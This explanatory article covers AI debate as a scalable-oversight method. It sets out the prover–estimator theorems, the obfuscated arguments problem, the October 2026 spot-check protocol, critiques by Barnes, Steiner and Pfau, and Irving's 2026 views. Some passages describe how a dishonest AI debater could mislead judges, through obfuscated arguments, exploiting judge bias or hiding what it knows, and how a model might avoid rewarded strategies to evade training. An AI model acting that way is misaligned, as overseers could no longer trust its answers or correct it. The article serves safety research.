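For arguments built this way, independence matters for safety as well as usefulness. The soundness theorem assumes that the combining rule gives the right verdict whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. Suppose the judge accepts "most of these studies found that the drug works" as proof that it does, on the assumption that the studies were independent. If the studies share a flaw, Alice can truthfully report what each one found and still reach a false conclusion. Bob has no false subclaim to doubt, and nothing in the protocol checks for independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving list this as an open problem and ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could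 tell if they are independent.

Completeness also requires what the paper calls provability, meaning that Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, not just to the original question. Irving explained in the same discussion that without this condition stability would be too easy to get. Algebraic tricks can restate a problem so that its answer has plenty of independent support, but from facts that no debater could work out.

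### The theorems

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has a part for each kind of Alice. Let *d* be the number of splits and *V* Alice's expected total reward. In the later version, the two parts are:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that earns *V* ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of the questions, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.
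- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size holds her average reward to *V* ≤ P(Alice is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving Bob more computing power.

With ρ = 3 and three splits, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/81 on average. An Alice who is right on half the questions earns at most about half that, if Bob responds well. The developers could therefore tell from her average reward whether training had worked.

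Theorem 6.2 turns this into a prediction about training. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. If Alice answers a share *w* of the questions wrongly, then by soundness Bob can limit her reward to (1 − *w*)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. By completeness, she could get almost 1/ρ^(*d*+1) by switching to honesty. At equilibrium she can't gain much by switching, so *w* must be small. The probability that her answer is correct is at least 1 − 4ε in the 2025 version and more than 1 − 5ε in the later one, where ε sets how closely the conditions must hold. With ε = 0.01, the later bound means she is right on more than 95% of questions.

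The guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so it doesn't identify the remaining 5% or apply to any particular question. It also requires Bob to adapt to whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues note that his winning strategy may depend on hers in a complicated way, which makes such an equilibrium harder to train for than one where honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the opponent does. The paper's advice is to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has nearly caught up with her.

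### What the bounds cost

The theorem's Bob is small only in an asymptotic sense, meaning that his size grows slowly as questions get longer. For questions of *n* bits, it is at most proportional to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²

The exponential factor arises because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims. The authors therefore treat *q* as a fixed number that doesn't grow with the question.

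With nine subclaims per split, three splits, questions of 1,000 bits, ρ = 3 and ε = 0.01, η has to be about 0.0001. Leaving out the unknown constant, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁰ steps, each of which may involve running Alice. The tree has only 729 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take far less computation. The theoretical advantage appears only in much deeper trees, where checking every claim is infeasible. With 99 subclaims per split and ρ = 4, three splits produce 970,299 claims at the bottom, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is only on the order of 4³, or 64, but 2^(3*q*) is then about 10⁸⁹.

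Stability makes this worse, because an argument becomes stable by including more evidence at each split, and every extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's size by at least eight. In the 2025 voting construction, *q* is at most proportional to *c* × (8/ε)^*c*, where *n*^*c* bounds the time needed to check the full argument. Even with *c* = 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 80 subclaims, again ignoring constants, which makes 2^(3*q*) about 10⁷². A trained network might find good probabilities with far less computation than the proof allows for, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

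Irving and his colleagues didn't present the protocol as a ready-made training method, and suggested that experimenters keep its main features rather than copy it exactly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a simplified version, using reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models were small and their debates shallow. Learning also failed even without deliberate obfuscation, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol can withstand it.

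## Did researchers accept that the obfuscated arguments problem was solved?

Researchers accepted the theorems, but not that they solved the problem. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover–estimator debate in June 2025, they called it robust to obfuscated arguments, but added that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes replied beneath the announcement that she was impressed by the technical work, and that setting up the problem so that one could prove meaningful things about it was a big accomplishment. But she didn't think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and believed the authors were going to change it. Brown-Cohen was still citing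 the paper under that title in October 2026.

Irving wrote that he agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the British AI Security Institute, did not see why she thought the result mattered so little. He pointed out that obfuscation now threatened only completeness, meaning that the protocol might fail to reward an honest debater but would not reward a liar. He thought this would be new to most people who knew about the problem. He also asked whether she was worried that the Bob in the proof is too inefficient to matter in practice.

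Barnes answered that she had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The 2020 report's goal was a way to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved its examples.

The proof behind the quick primality test, one of those examples, is correct but depends on every one of its many steps, so a dishonest Bob can spread a little doubt over each. The protocol stops Alice from gaining from her false list of intervals, but it gives hardly any reward for the true proof.

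Barnes still saw two ways debate might work. One is that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up. Her recipe for building them from statements that are 50% likely might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest players in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and perhaps they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she could easily think of things a debater could know without having a compact and stable argument for them. Christiano's example is unsupervised translation. An AI that has learned a language from raw text may translate a sentence correctly, but its grounds for doing so are scattered across everything it has read.

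She also hoped for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Debaters can use mathematical concepts to decide quickly whether a lemma in the primality proof is correct, but they have no comparable way to find which interval contains a factor. With such a protocol, the judge could trust the long proof but not the list of intervals, even though a single wrong step would invalidate either one.

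### Objections to the assumptions

Another reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes named any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that requires every step to be correct. The 2025 definition of stability excluded these arguments. The later definition allows them, but the resources they require rise steeply with the number of steps. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate moves down the tree.

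A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the proof gives both debaters the same heuristics, as a shared set of functions that either can call. He admitted that he and his co-authors had worked with this assumption for so many years that they had failed to state it explicitly. He wrote that developers should use similar models and also give Bob access to Alice's thoughts or her context, and then she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. The theorem therefore assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows, and the protocol needs some other assurance that he does.

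Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. Suppose people tend to rate claims with a negative tone as improbable, whatever their content. Alice could exploit this bias because she writes the subclaims and picks the one to pursue. Bob could try to predict what people would say, but the probabilities they give may not be consistent. Alice could then catch him either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself.

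Irving accepted that this could break the scheme. He described debate as a shortcut through a huge computation in which people would judge every branch. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would give safe results despite some errors, and whether debate training reaches one of them. Systematic bias can spoil the full computation before debate begins. In a May 2025 post on human error, he had discussed protocols that could withstand some kinds of systematic mistake, but still called such mistakes a big issue. He was particularly concerned about safety research done by AI, because many organisations plan to supervise it with scalable oversight and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

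Even a sound protocol with good judges would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, lists what else such an argument needs:

- **Exploration guarantees.** Developers need evidence that a model isn't avoiding highly rewarded strategies so that training can't reinforce them.
- **Good human input.** The judgements at the bottom of the debate have to be accurate enough.
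- **Online training.** Training has to continue while the system is in use, to correct behaviour that earlier training missed.
- **A low-stakes setting.** No single mistake can be disastrous, since training corrects mistakes only after they occur.

The last condition excludes many of the uses people worry about most. An AI that can do irreversible harm with one action needs some other safeguard.

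### The October 2026 protocol

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen but not Irving, published a successor to prover–estimator debate. The new protocol covers the same class of problems and replaces Bob's probability estimates with a spot check.

In their example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (just over one in four) of picking one she is wrong about.

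Suppose Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the majority, and Bob might have only one chance in 50 of picking it. Under the new rules he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses immediately.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't add up to her answer on the current claim, she loses.
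2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument, ρ. If it is above a limit fixed in advance, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.
4. After *d* splits, the judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would reverse the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the sum over all subclaims as small as possible, and that sum is ρ. He then draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's verdict is false, her false answers have a total weight of at least 1, so he draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

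Complexity theorists already called this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the 2025 stability condition. Calculating it may involve an exponential number of possible sets of errors when the combining rule is complicated, but it is trivial for a majority vote, even with 99 subclaims. The 2025 bound on Bob's size was enormous in that case.

Bob's method depends only on the combining rule and Alice's latest answers, and he doesn't have to adapt to her strategy. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, so training no longer has to aim for a Stackelberg equilibrium. The new guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it holds for each question and not just on average. Alice must still know the answer to every subclaim, and the judge must still be able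 to recognise a valid way of combining them.

### The price of a sensitive argument

Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every split, so he is only guaranteed a 1/ρ^*d* chance of exposing a lie in one debate. The table shows this chance for arguments that split three times, into 99 subclaims each time, giving 970,299 claims at the bottom. It assumes the developers set the limit on ρ high enough to allow each argument.

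| Argument at each split | ρ | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 66 of 99 in support | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority needed, 50 of 99 in support | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

With ρ = 4, about 300 repetitions would expose a lie with 99% probability, far fewer than the number of claims at the bottom. If all the subclaims must be true, ρ equals *q*, the number of subclaims per split. Then ρ^*d* equals *q*^*d*, the size of the whole tree, so debate takes no less work than checking everything.

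Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times to be right with probability 1 − ε. If they ask fewer questions, there is some set of bottom claims that they are unlikely to ask about and whose reversal would change the final answer, so they would give nearly the same verdicts whether the original claim was true or false.

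The count includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say. The 2023 protocol could settle the same argument by asking a human one question, but the debaters would first have to work through the whole tree. The lower bound means somebody has to do that work if the argument needs every step.

This makes Barnes's objection precise. If an honest proof fails whenever any step fails, verifying it by this sort of debate takes as much work as reading it all. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgements, because one should be suspicious of a conclusion that a single doubtful judgement could overturn. This is reasonable for a literature review but less so for mathematics or software, where one wrong line can ruin a result and the honest argument may have no version that is less vulnerable to a single error.

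They see two possible ways past the bound. One is to look inside the black box, as theorists did for ordinary computations in the 1990s, but this would require something like reading the code of human judgement, which they consider implausible. The other is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. This is close to Barnes's hope for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where a flaw is.

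### Experiments too weak to find the problem

Experiments have not yet shown how often real questions have stable arguments. In his 2025 reply to Barnes, Irving wrote that follow-up studies of scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". As a result, he thought, too little experimental work had gone into the details. He wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

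Barnes thought the usual experimental design was part of the trouble. If researchers only test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. She preferred to have well-trained judges engage deeply with a question, and to test whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. Irving said he had been making the same point to Pfau.

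By that standard, the results so far provide little evidence about obfuscation. Li and colleagues say that model experiments from 2023 and 2024 gave some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. They also point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system whose mathematical training used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. This suggests that a form of debate can be useful in large-scale training, but mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Guan and Hou's small models had trouble learning prover–estimator debate at all.

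Pfau suggested a test closer to the kind of judgement researchers need, in which debaters argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear. It is hard to say what would count as independent evidence here, which makes the task a good test of whether stable arguments are common. Pfau expected models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions anyway. He thought debate's practical value depended on how much work it would take to make this transfer more reliable.

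### Irving's position in 2026

In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving said of the obfuscated arguments problem, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that he had not fully understood it himself until a couple of years earlier. He thought there was a good chance that any method of scalable oversight would run into it once AI systems are well beyond human ability. These methods include amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

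He also said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work reliably for superintelligent models. The 2025 theorems he coauthored don't prove this, because they guarantee a useful result only if honest debaters have stable arguments, and nobody knows how often they do.

Current models are also poor stand-ins for the debaters in the theory. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, but Irving said models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. If so, experiments with these models can't show whether long debates work. This decay may also help explain why Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals.

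Irving still believes in setting capable opponents against each other. He gave the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who wrote bills with hidden clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after they had passed the bills. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out beforehand, and the trick would have failed. An obfuscated argument is harder to deal with because even an equally skilled opponent can't find the flaw.

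When asked which techniques he would bet on, Irving named a combination of scalable oversight, a better understanding of how models learn, and work on personas, the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human text. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, follows the same approach. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues launched it in June 2026 with the post *Sequent*, titled after the organisation's original name. Its founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its initial funding from the philanthropic funder is $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

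Debate is one of this portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", according to the founders of Resolution. They consider debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 describe what debaters do at equilibrium, so they don't settle whether training can get there. The founders hope that learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training reaches. They aim to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

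In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning superintelligent AI is extremely difficult, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns naming beliefs the other might reject, while the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond current human institutions, Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving is not confident of success. He told 80,000 Hours that alignment may require hitting a very precise target, "in which case we're not going to make it", and that AI developers should already have slowed down.
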